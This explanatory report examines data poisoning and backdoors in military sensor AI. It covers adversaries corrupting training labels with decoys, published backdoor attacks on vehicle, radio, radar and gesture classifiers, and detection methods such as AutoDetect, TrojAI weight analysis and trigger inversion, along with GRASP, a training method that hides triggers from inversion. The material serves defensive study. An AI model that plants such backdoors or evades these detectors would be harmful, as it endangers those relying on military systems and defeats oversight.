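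The adversary also controls the number of decoys, and adding more can make a larger share of the "launcher" labels wrong even if the analysts are as accurate as before. Suppose analysts correctly recognise 95 per cent of real launchers and mistake 10 per cent of decoys for real ones. If they see 100 launchers and 100 decoys, they will apply the label "launcher" to 95 real launchers and 10 decoys, so about 10 per cent of those labels will be wrong. If the adversary puts out 900 decoys instead, the analysts will mislabel 90 of them, and nearly half of the "launcher" labels (90 of 185) will be wrong.

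A model trained on those labels would probably raise more false alarms, because it would learn that things with the features of an inflatable are launchers. An adversary who wants to hide real launchers would instead have to disguise them as something harmless. If analysts label a launcher under a lorry's canvas cover "truck", the model learns to ignore launchers that look like that.

Correctly labelled data can also poison a model. An adversary could cover ordinary trucks with an unusual pattern for months, and the military it is targeting would film them and correctly label them "truck". A model trained on that footage might learn to associate the pattern with trucks, and might then mistake a launcher covered in the same pattern for a truck. This would be a clean-label backdoor made with physical objects, and like most such backdoors, it would probably need many examples to work.

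An adversary can also use radar signals to mislead analysts, who tend to confirm an identification by the known location of a system. If the adversary has put one system's transmitter beside a convincing model of another, this check will confirm the wrong answer. A crew could also spend peacetime transmitting in a mode it never intends to use in war, filling the opponent's emitter library and training data with accurate but useless recordings.

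Analysts have the best chance of noticing a staged scene if they can compare several sensors. A simple inflatable decoy looks right in a photograph but not in a thermal image, because it has no warm engine. Sometimes analysts discover a fake launcher later, when a missile hits it and nothing burns. That helps the model only if someone finds the archived recording and corrects its label before the next training run. Rapid retraining on field data leaves little time for this.

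The adversary faces serious difficulties too. It cannot choose which recordings the opponent will use. In Ukraine's archive, for example, only a small share of the videos have labels, so most recordings of a decoy might never be used to train a model. The adversary also cannot control the labels, and usually cannot test the finished model to see whether the poisoning worked. If analysts recognise the decoys and label them as such, the adversary has given the opponent examples for training a decoy detector.

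For these reasons, staged data is probably better suited to making a model generally less reliable than to planting a precise fault. An army that uses decoys only to draw fire may also corrupt its opponent's training data unintentionally. There is good evidence that decoys mislead people and software during operations. The claim that they also corrupt models is an inference from how armed forces build their datasets, and no documented case supports it so far.

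### What Chinese military writers say about deceiving AI

Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), openly discuss this kind of deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a body of writing on "counter-AI warfare" that treats an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power as three targets. The PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that attacking all three at once works best.

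Much of the advice on falsifying data is about changing what sensors record. It suggests using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of a different one, and even to imitate its engine vibration. Other advice is closer to poisoning, such as inserting corrupted examples into an opponent's data. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among its techniques.

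These texts show what PLA authors want their forces to be able to do. There is less evidence of what the forces have done, and most of it comes from exercises. In a drill at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, decoy guns and imitated troop signatures fooled one side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. That side appeared to destroy the other's artillery, but many of its targets were fake. Firing revealed its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The officers running the exercise announced the losses, and the commander who had set the trap explained it afterwards. The drill demonstrated deception during a battle, and there is no sign that anyone trained a model on the recordings.

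In August 2023 a PLA Air Force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its exercises so that pilots could practise telling them apart. Chinese companies sell equipment that could be used for such training or to deceive an enemy. Defense One mentions full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visible light together, and simulators that play back recorded radar signals. Comparing several sensors would be a weaker defence against products like these. However, a catalogue shows only that something is for sale. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found requests for deepfake technology in PLA procurement documents, but these show only what the PLA wanted to buy.

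PLA writers also worry that their own military's training data could be poisoned. PLA Daily warned that commanders who depend too much on AI may amplify biases in its training data. Recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track their data.

### A proposal for the United States to poison adversaries' data

In an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Conti proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, in peacetime if necessary, so that the AI misidentifies American equipment or misreads the battlefield. This is Conti's personal view, not the academy's. Conti expects a further benefit if the adversary finds out, because commanders who no longer trust their targeting software might go back to slower human methods.

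Conti's legal argument is that data poisoning counts as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which defines the term as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government acknowledging its role. The president must formally approve each operation, and Congress must be notified. The Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities does not mention poisoning, but Conti reads it as allowing defence intelligence units to exploit foreign military technology if they have the proper authority. An intelligence agency would lead the operation and the Pentagon would provide technical help, much as the CIA and the military worked together on the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

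That precedent supports only the division of labour and has little bearing on whether a state may corrupt another state's data. Title 50 is also domestic law, so it can determine who in Washington must approve an operation but not whether the operation would breach international law.

Conti takes limits from the law of armed conflict, while accepting that it does not formally apply in peacetime. Under the principle of distinction, the poisoned data should affect only military systems. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage, and Conti claims only that poisoned data would make a model statistically more likely to misidentify something, not that it would guarantee an error.

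Conti raises the objection that others can do the same to the United States. American developers are particularly exposed because they use so many open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. Conti replies that adversaries are developing these methods anyway, so the country should prepare for both attack and defence. The Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare gives this some support. But if American models do depend more on outside data, the United States may have more to lose than its rivals from states routinely poisoning one another's datasets.

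The risk to civilians is harder to address. Conti suggests designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But an attacker can rarely test the finished model, and experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed that a backdoor's strength can depend on clean data the attacker never sees. The risk is also greater if the poison makes a model see tanks where there are none, which could direct fire at buses, than if it makes the model overlook American tanks, which does not by itself direct fire at anyone. Conti expects that some adversaries would keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things. If it then killed civilians, they could blame the United States, perhaps with evidence.

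Poisoning could also contribute to escalation. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability and that proposals for governing the technology rarely address this. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that physical damage and casualties will continue to determine whether a conflict escalates, with or without AI, but that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misjudgement. A poisoned model that reports an attack that isn't happening could lead to casualties, and neither side might know why.

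### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

An incident in 2026 shows how quickly false information from an AI system can lead to military action. The original CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

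Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes CNN's findings, which rest on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look like something commanders normally trust. Officials found the mistake, which one source said had "almost started a war," when they looked at the report more closely. By then, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

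None of the accounts suggests that anyone had tampered with the data. In their telling, a chatbot made an ordinary error and an analyst passed it on. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Some details changed in the retelling. Homeland Security News Wire says the cargo was going to Iran, but Ynetnews gives no destination.

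The incident was therefore not data poisoning, though the report could have become bad training data. If officials had not caught the error, a false document in the official format would have stayed in the files, and the Pentagon has discussed training language models on reports of this kind.

### Known cases of deliberate poisoning

Most publicly known cases of deliberate poisoning are civilian. Hershkovitz illustrates the threat with four cases, none of which involves a military model. In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through what they wrote to it. In 2023 researchers demonstrated how the LAION and Wikipedia datasets could be poisoned, but did not poison them. A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

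The remaining case is the closest to a state operation. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has spread propaganda into places where AI developers collect text, including Wikipedia. Popular chatbots have cited its sites, according to ExecutiveGov. But the chatbots may only have found these pages while searching for answers, so the citations do not prove that the propaganda changed what the underlying models learned.

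Neither Conti nor Defense One gives an example of a poisoned military model, although both had good reason to include one. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of software and data at the US Army's acquisition office, told a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now." Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reports that Swanson was much less sure how to check. The Army had asked about a hundred companies how to run a secure pipeline for updating its models, and none had a good answer.

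The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker would want to keep a working backdoor secret for a war, and an armed force that found one would have reasons not to announce it. A fault may also have an innocent cause. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that work like a planted backdoor but come from misleading patterns in honest data, such as photos in which cows always stand on grass. The model's owner may never learn whether anyone planted the weakness.

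## How well do poisoning attacks work on military sensor models?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a poisoned military model, so the evidence comes from experiments. Most experiments have used models that process everyday photographs or text. A few have used the kinds of data that military sensors record, and their main results range from about 5 to 95 per cent success. Much of that difference depends on what each team assumed an attacker could do, such as change labels or edit files.

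### Photographs of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch institute TNO, ran the experiment closest to a military one. They gathered 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from public sources and marked 2,438 vehicles in them. They then fine-tuned two pretrained object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. An object detector both locates and classifies objects, so an attacker could try to make it miss vehicles, report vehicles that aren't there or put them in the wrong place. The researchers tried to make it misclassify vehicles.

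The researchers adapted an existing attack called BadDet. In a chosen share of the training images, they put a small colourful square in the top left corner and changed the label of every vehicle to "military truck". This requires an attacker who can alter both the images and the labels. If the attack worked, the detector would call any vehicle a military truck whenever the square was in the picture. They tried nine sizes of square, the largest covering about 2.4 per cent of the image.

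| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The ranges cover all nine square sizes. A perfect F1 score is 100, and the score falls when a detector misses objects or mislabels them.

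With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack failed at least nine times out of ten. With 40 per cent poisoned, it worked up to 52.2 per cent of the time, but the detector with that result scored 71.5 on clean images, down from 94.2. Testers would probably notice such a drop. They could also find the poison by looking at the data, since even with 20 per cent poisoned, a random sample of 30 images has a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned image (1 − 0.8^30).

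BadDet reported better results with YOLOv3 on two standard collections of everyday photographs. At a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, the attack worked 48.5 per cent of the time on one and 75.7 per cent on the other. The small size of the TNO dataset may partly explain the difference. Twenty per cent of its 1,456 images is fewer than 300, and experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

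### How mislabelling inflates the success rate

Even the modest TNO figures probably overstate the square's effect. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the detector mislabeled a vehicle as a truck in an image with the square. But the detectors often made this mistake at least as frequently on images without the square.

The false labels can explain this. At a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, nearly a third of the training images had every vehicle labelled "military truck". A detector could fit those labels by learning that the square means "truck", which is what the attacker wants. It could also learn that trucks sometimes look like tanks or cars, a confusion that the bad labels would cause even without the square.

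Suppose a tester shows a detector 200 images of tanks with the square, and it labels 60 of them as trucks, an attack success rate of 30 per cent. The tester then removes the square from the same images, and the detector still labels 54 of them, or 27 per cent, as trucks. The square has added only three percentage points. An enemy would gain almost nothing by fixing it to a real tank, because the detector mislabels nearly as many tanks without it.

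The published scores fit this explanation fairly well. For YOLOv10, the square size with the highest success rate also had the lowest score on clean images, at poisoning rates of both 20 and 30 per cent. Liezenga and colleagues added the 20 per cent test to separate the effect of the square from that of the labels, but the attack barely worked at that rate. They suspect that the labels caused most of the mistakes, and consider poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped.

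The success rate also did not vary consistently with the size of the square. An attacker would need trial and error to find a good combination, which is difficult without access to the defender's detector.

These results don't show that military detectors are safe from poisoning, because the researchers tested only one type of attack. They point out that attacks on image classifiers can succeed with far less poison and with correct labels. If someone adapted those methods to object detectors, the danger would be much greater. The researchers also ran the experiment entirely on computers, adding the squares digitally, and most of the photographs showed vehicles from ground level, whereas drones photograph them from above.

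### Radio signals

An attack on a radio classifier worked much better. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, targeted a neural network that identifies which of 11 types of modulation a signal uses. Modulation is the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave.

The attack's trigger is a faint distortion produced by the transmitter's power amplifier. An amplifier strengthens a signal only up to a limit and flattens any peaks above it. The attacker finds points in the signal that are less than 10 per cent below the limit and raises them slightly above it, so that the amplifier flattens them too and distorts the signal. The attacker also relabels the distorted signals as one chosen type of modulation, so the network learns to associate that type with the distortion. To use the backdoor later, the attacker transmits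 a copy of the distortion at the same time as somebody else's signal, and the two combine on their way to the receiver.

The researchers poisoned 5 per cent of a set of 10,000 short signals. When the signal was about six times as strong as the noise, the attack worked around 95 per cent of the time. Two earlier attacks needed poisoning rates of 12 and 15 per cent to do as well. The success rate stayed above 92 per cent even when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. On signals without the trigger, the poisoned network's accuracy was within about 2 per cent of a clean network's, so testers would have little reason to suspect an attack. The similar accuracy also makes mislabelling alone an unlikely explanation for the success rate, although it may be the explanation in the TNO experiment.

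The attack is "physical" in that the trigger arises in the transmitter, before anyone records the signal. But Salmi and Bogucka simulated the amplifier, the radio channel and the noise, and transmitted nothing over the air. Real amplifiers distort signals in more complicated ways than the simulation's simple cut-off. The attacker would also have to send the trigger at the right moment and strength to combine with the other signal.

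Controlling the labels is a bigger problem. Creating the trigger in the transmitter saves the attacker from breaking into a well-guarded dataset, but the attacker still has to change the labels, which the people who compile the dataset normally assign. An enemy who could only transmit signals would therefore have to mislead those analysts too. Other researchers have built backdoors for radio classifiers that work with correct labels, but their attackers edited the recorded signals. Each of these attacks requires changing either the labels or the recorded signals.

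### Radar images

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor for classifiers of synthetic aperture radar images. They start with random patterns of pixels and improve them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes small changes. A pattern is better the more often it makes the classifier choose the attacker's class and the less it alters the image. The poisoned classifier's error rate on ordinary images must also stay close to that of a clean classifier.

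The amount a trigger pattern alters an image can be measured by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives √(100 × 0.01) = 1, the same as changing a single pixel by 1. A low value is meant to keep the trigger invisible, although a person might notice the single large change sooner than the hundred small ones.

The researchers tested the attack on six types of neural network, using the MSTAR vehicle images and FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ship images. It had a higher success rate and was less visible than the five existing attacks they compared it with.

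This kind of attack suits someone who can edit files, and anyone who can alter the images in a training set can often alter the labels too. It would be much harder to carry out with a real vehicle, because a tank crew can change a radar image only by changing what the tank reflects. A faint pattern of scattered pixels would be difficult to reproduce with pieces of metal and might disappear when the radar passed at a different angle. A backdoor that works against MSTAR's mostly grassy backgrounds may also behave differently on other terrain.

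### Metal reflectors

Bi, Singha and colleagues tested a trigger with a real radar in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*. Their system recognises six hand gestures, such as a push or a swipe, from the echoes of a short-range radar. Three people made each gesture 40 times at each of 12 positions, which gave 8,640 recordings. Without poisoning, the system was right 99.4 per cent of the time.

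The trigger was a square of aluminium sheet, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, taped to the person's body. The researchers used a simulation to find the best place for it. Each recording is a sequence of 32 radar images, and the researchers worked out which images most influenced the result. To poison a recording of a push, they replaced its eight most influential images with ones made while someone was wearing the metal, then labelled the recording "pull".

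The researchers trained the system on recordings from a dormitory hallway and attacked it in a classroom. At a poisoning rate of 40 per cent, it mistook a push for a pull 84 per cent of the time when the person wore the metal. With the metal hidden under clothing, the figure was 82 per cent. Making the system confuse less similar gestures was harder, but worked more than 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean recordings fell to between 90 and 95 per cent.

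Some of this success could also come from mislabelling. Suppose the clean test covered all six gestures equally and the system got 5 per cent of the answers wrong. If all the errors were on pushes, it would have misread 30 per cent of ordinary pushes. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the 84 per cent was due to the metal.

The poisoning rate is also unclear, because the researchers don't say what the 40 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of the recordings of one gesture, the attacker corrupted less than 7 per cent of the dataset. If it is a share of the whole dataset, the attacker would have to be one of the developer's main suppliers.

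Bi and colleagues assume that the attacker is one of several people who contribute recordings and the developer accepts their labels. This could happen to a defence company that buys data from many sources. The assumptions don't fit an enemy who puts metal on a vehicle and waits for the opponent to record it, because that enemy couldn't choose the labels or replace individual images. When the researchers poisoned the first eight images instead of the most influential ones, the success rate fell to 57 per cent.

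Even so, the experiment shows that a cheap object with no electronics can activate a backdoor in a real radar system, in a room where the system was not trained. The people were at most two metres from the radar. Military radars observe vehicles from thousands of times as far away, and none of these studies tested a trigger at such distances.

### RAND's case that attacks are hard

Some researchers had already questioned whether attacks described in academic papers would work in a war. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from US cameras, imaging radars and systems that analyse intercepted speech. The enemy attacked finished models without tampering with their training data.

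For the camera test, the researchers designed colourful patches to confuse three object detectors. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detectors. When they added the patches to images digitally, the detectors found almost nothing. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the high desert. The patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer make out the patterns. At the distances from which military aircraft would watch, the researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

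Hiding a vehicle is even harder on video. Even if a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average (100 ÷ 30), which is often enough to track it. This calculation favours the defender because it treats each frame as independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

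In the radar test, simulated metal reflectors on MSTAR vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. In the speech test, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated attack. The sophisticated attack lowered a system's accuracy at recognising speakers from 82 per cent to 70 per cent. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the researchers added static and to 32 per cent when they slightly reduced the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second.

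One of the study's experiments also measured how much stolen training data helps an attacker. The researchers trained a simple classifier on small everyday photographs, and it was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with a complete copy of the model reduced this to 8 per cent. An attacker with both the training data and the model's design reduced it to 10 per cent, one with only the data to 16 per cent, and one with neither to 18 per cent.

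Theft therefore gained the attacker little in this case, but similar photographs were easy to get. Stealing recordings of a secret radar would probably help an attacker much more if they had no comparable recordings. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting training data and model parameters.

### Does RAND's argument apply to poisoning?

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out digital tampering along the data supply chain and decoys that make a model detect objects that aren't there. Their conclusion that attacks pose little risk therefore applies to hiding objects from a model that hasn't been tampered with. Each kind of poisoning has to be tested separately to see whether the conclusion holds.

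Any backdoor trigger attached to a vehicle must be visible to the camera and keep working from frame to frame. In the TNO experiment, the best success rate with 20 per cent of the data poisoned was 10 per cent. At 30 frames a second, such an attack would fail in about 27 of them. With 40 per cent poisoned, the best attack would still fail in about 14. If the opponent also uses radar or thermal cameras, a trigger designed for an ordinary camera won't work on them.

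Poisoning makes it easier to find a pattern that works. To fool a finished model, an attacker has to find an existing weakness, and the patterns that exploit it often depend on fine detail that disappears with distance. An attacker who poisons the training data can choose the pattern first and train the model to respond to it. A large, plain shape might remain visible from much higher than RAND's patches did, though none of these experiments tested one from the air. Poisoning attacks that need no trigger don't depend on a pattern being visible to the camera.

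RAND's main remedy, retraining, is also less reliable against poisoning. The researchers argue that an attack on a finished model may work only once, because the defender can quickly retrain the model on examples of the attack. But retraining is also how poisoned data enters a model, and it helps only if the defender has noticed the deception and labelled the new examples correctly.

RAND also assumes that an enemy who has broken into a military network could do worse than alter a few pixels. This is a good reason to doubt that an attacker would tamper with individual images as they arrive from a sensor. The argument is weaker for training data, which an attacker may be able to corrupt at a supplier without entering a military network. The main difficulty in poisoning is therefore getting enough false examples and labels into the dataset. The experiments on sensor data mostly assume the attacker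 can already do this.

### SABER

DARPA set up the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to test such attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says researchers have not practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". The 2025 announcement of the programme, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, adds that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled all the data and could look inside the model.

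SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack two existing systems, an unmanned ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain and a small autonomous drone. The plan allowed nine months and four experiments for each system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, said that security work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and data pipeline around it.

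*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to companies, marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a military AI system. An enemy could poison the training data by changing the environment that the sensors record or by gaining access to the database. The SABER programme also covers theft, because an enemy could query the finished model to reconstruct its training data.

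For the ground vehicle, the main measure is how much an attack reduces its average speed. For the drone, it is how often the mission fails. Bastian combines the damage with the time and money the attack took in one score for the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the aim is to raise it 40 per cent above the starting level by the end of each nine-month period.

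Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 12, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If the red team then finds a way to do the same thing at a lower cost and C falls to 0.1, R rises by 25 per cent to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, although the vehicle goes no slower. A reader would need the separate figures for damage, time and cost to judge the danger to a military system.

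DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) does not guarantee that the teams operating the vehicles will have to train on data the red team has poisoned, but it says "we will test poisoned data pipelines". If the operators are free to reject the data, the exercise could show how often poisoned data reaches the model. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about its targets, from full access to almost none, which could show how much an attacker's success depends on inside knowledge. The programme excludes large language models and does not develop defences.

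DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. In February 2026 it announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and assess the vehicles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so work could continue until 2028. Outsiders may learn little even then, because DARPA runs SABER as a Secret-level programme and must approve anything that participants want to publish.

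## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be found and repaired?

Deleting a poisoned image before training is much easier than removing what a model has learned from it. But few developers look at every image in a large dataset, so they need software to pick out the suspicious ones.

### Screening images with AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues found that their patch attack on vehicle detectors needed a lot of poisoned data. They also built AutoDetect, a filter to find images with such patches. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder makes larger errors on unfamiliar images than on the kinds it was trained on. The researchers trained theirs on a public collection of everyday photographs, which rarely contain garish artificial squares like the patches.

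AutoDetect first rebuilds an image and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the 320-by-320-pixel image and averages the errors inside the window at each position. It flags the image if the highest of these averages is unusually large compared with the averages from a small set of clean images. For the military vehicle photographs, this set contained only 99 images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

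The researchers tested the filter on a set that contained every image twice, once clean and once with a patch 25 pixels wide. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. On the military photographs, AutoDetect reached 0.941. PAD, an existing method that looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, reached 0.902, and PaDiM, a method for spotting faulty products in factories, reached 0.538. Factory methods are designed for nearly identical pictures of the same product, and photographs of vehicles vary far too much for them.

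PAD needs no clean images for comparison, so it could help a developer who has none. But it did much worse than AutoDetect on the everyday photographs (0.633 against 0.965), and it was so slow that the researchers ran it on only a tenth of them.

AutoDetect's main weakness is small patches. On the everyday photographs, its AUC fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, about the same as guessing. This is because it averages the error over a window, which dilutes the error from a small patch. Suppose the error is 0.50 on a patch and 0.05 everywhere else. A patch 25 pixels wide fills the window, so the average is 0.50. A patch 10 pixels wide fills only 100 of the window's 625 pixels, so the average is about 0.12, and a clump of leaves might produce the same value. A smaller window raised the AUC to 0.831 for the 15-pixel patches, but no window size worked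 well for the 10-pixel ones. The researchers doubt that such small patches can poison a model, but their attack results don't settle this, because mislabelling may have caused most of the model's errors.

The patch's appearance also affects how easily it is detected. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to detect than a checkerboard, which has sharp contrasts that are rare in photographs.

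Other kinds of poison would probably get past AutoDetect at any size. It examines only the picture, so it can't detect a wrong label, such as "truck" on an ordinary photograph of a tank. A genuine photograph of an inflatable launcher would also contain nothing for it to detect. Liezenga and colleagues expect it to do badly against anything other than patches, such as faint changes spread across a whole image. They added all their patches digitally, so nobody knows how well the filter would find a patch fixed to a real vehicle. They also didn't train a model on the filtered images to see whether the attack still worked.

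### When poison is rare

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms if few of the images are poisoned. Suppose 250 of a dataset's 100,000 images are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the clean images. It would flag 225 poisoned images and 9,975 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | 9,975 | 89,775 | 99,750 |
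| Total | 10,200 | 89,800 | 100,000 |

Only 2.2 per cent of the flagged images are poisoned (225 of 10,200). If half of all the images were poisoned, as in the AutoDetect test, 90 per cent of the images flagged by the same filter would be poisoned. The AUC would be the same, because it doesn't depend on how common the poison is.

The developer could delete everything the filter flags, but that would remove a tenth of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned images. Twenty-five might be too few to affect the model as a whole, but in the experiments on faces by Jagielski and colleagues, 29 were enough to seriously damage the model's performance on one subgroup. A filter like AutoDetect flags whatever it rebuilds badly, so the deleted clean images may include the rarest in the set. If camouflage netting is as hard to rebuild as a patch, the filter could remove most of the 40 pictures of a launcher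 under netting that the developer worked hard to collect.

Alternatively, people could check the flagged images. At ten seconds each, this would take about 28 hours, compared with 278 hours for the whole dataset. That is feasible, but it works only if the poison is visible. The reviewers would also see about 44 clean images for every poisoned one.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more poisoned images. If the filter caught 60 per cent of the poisoned images and flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones, it would flag 150 poisoned and about 1,000 clean images. About 13 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned, but 100 poisoned images would go undetected.

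### TrojAI's hidden test models

A developer can also inspect the finished model for a backdoor, or Trojan. IARPA's TrojAI programme paid several teams to write software that estimates the probability that a model contains one. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

NIST ran the tests as a series of rounds, each with its own task. For a typical round, the testers trained more than a hundred models, many of them with backdoors. They gave the teams some of these models, told them which ones had backdoors, and kept the rest secret. The teams then submitted finished detection programs, which NIST ran on machines without internet access so that no one could study a secret model by hand or adjust a program to suit it.

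Teams could submit new versions about twice a day, so they could have used their scores to tune their programs to the secret models. To check for this, NIST kept another set of models in reserve. In the round the testers examined most closely, programs often did better on the released models than on the secret ones, but no better on the secret models than on the reserve. The teams had therefore fitted their programs too closely to the released models, but had not tuned them to the secret ones through repeated submissions.

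### Weight analysis

Inspectors can examine a model's parameters, also called weights, without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, sometimes in a recognisable way. In an image classifier, for example, each class has its own set of weights in the last layer. If a trigger makes the model label every kind of vehicle "truck", the truck class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to more. If the totals for four classes were 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 9.3, an inspector would look more closely at the fourth.

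Most of the TrojAI programs combined many such clues. They calculated statistics for each layer, such as the highest, lowest and average weight, and trained a second model to recognise the combinations typical of a backdoor. One team's program checked a whole set of malware detectors in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99.

The method works less well on large models, because a backdoor in one can consist of tiny changes to a great many weights. It also produces only a probability, with no trigger to show as evidence. The second model needs examples to learn from, so a defence ministry might have to train a hundred clean and a hundred poisoned versions of a radar classifier before it could use the method.

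Inspection is easier if the developer has fine-tuned a known public model, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. This suits the way many military developers work, but it would reveal only a backdoor added during fine-tuning, since the subtraction would remove any backdoor already in the public model.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. The program adds a random pattern to some clean images, say of tanks. It calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to make the answer "truck" more likely, adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction, and repeats, while trying to keep the pattern small.

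With a large enough pattern, the program can make the model mistake almost any class for any other, but a backdoor lets a smaller pattern work. If changing 20 pixels is enough to make the model label tanks as trucks, but every other pair of classes needs at least 400, the model has probably learned a trigger. The inspector also gets an approximate copy of the trigger, which can help with repairs.

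The search takes a lot of computation. A classifier with ten classes has 90 combinations of true class and false answer, and for an object detector the search must also try many locations. Existing programs took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, 300 times TrojAI's limit. A team led by Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by abandoning unpromising searches early.

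The table gives AUC scores for four tasks from the TrojAI report. The right-hand column includes a few methods that look for signs of a trigger in the model's behaviour without fully reconstructing the trigger.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering a simulated agent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
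| Detecting the network traffic of hacked computers | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These results also depend on the share of models that have backdoors. In many rounds, it was about half. If only one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, a program that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models would raise mostly false alarms, and about 8 per cent of the models it flagged would have backdoors.

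An attacker who knows about trigger inversion can also prepare for it. One of the TrojAI teams developed a training method, GRASP, that changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. A step-by-step search then no longer leads to the trigger, but the backdoor works as well as before.

### Perfect scores on language models

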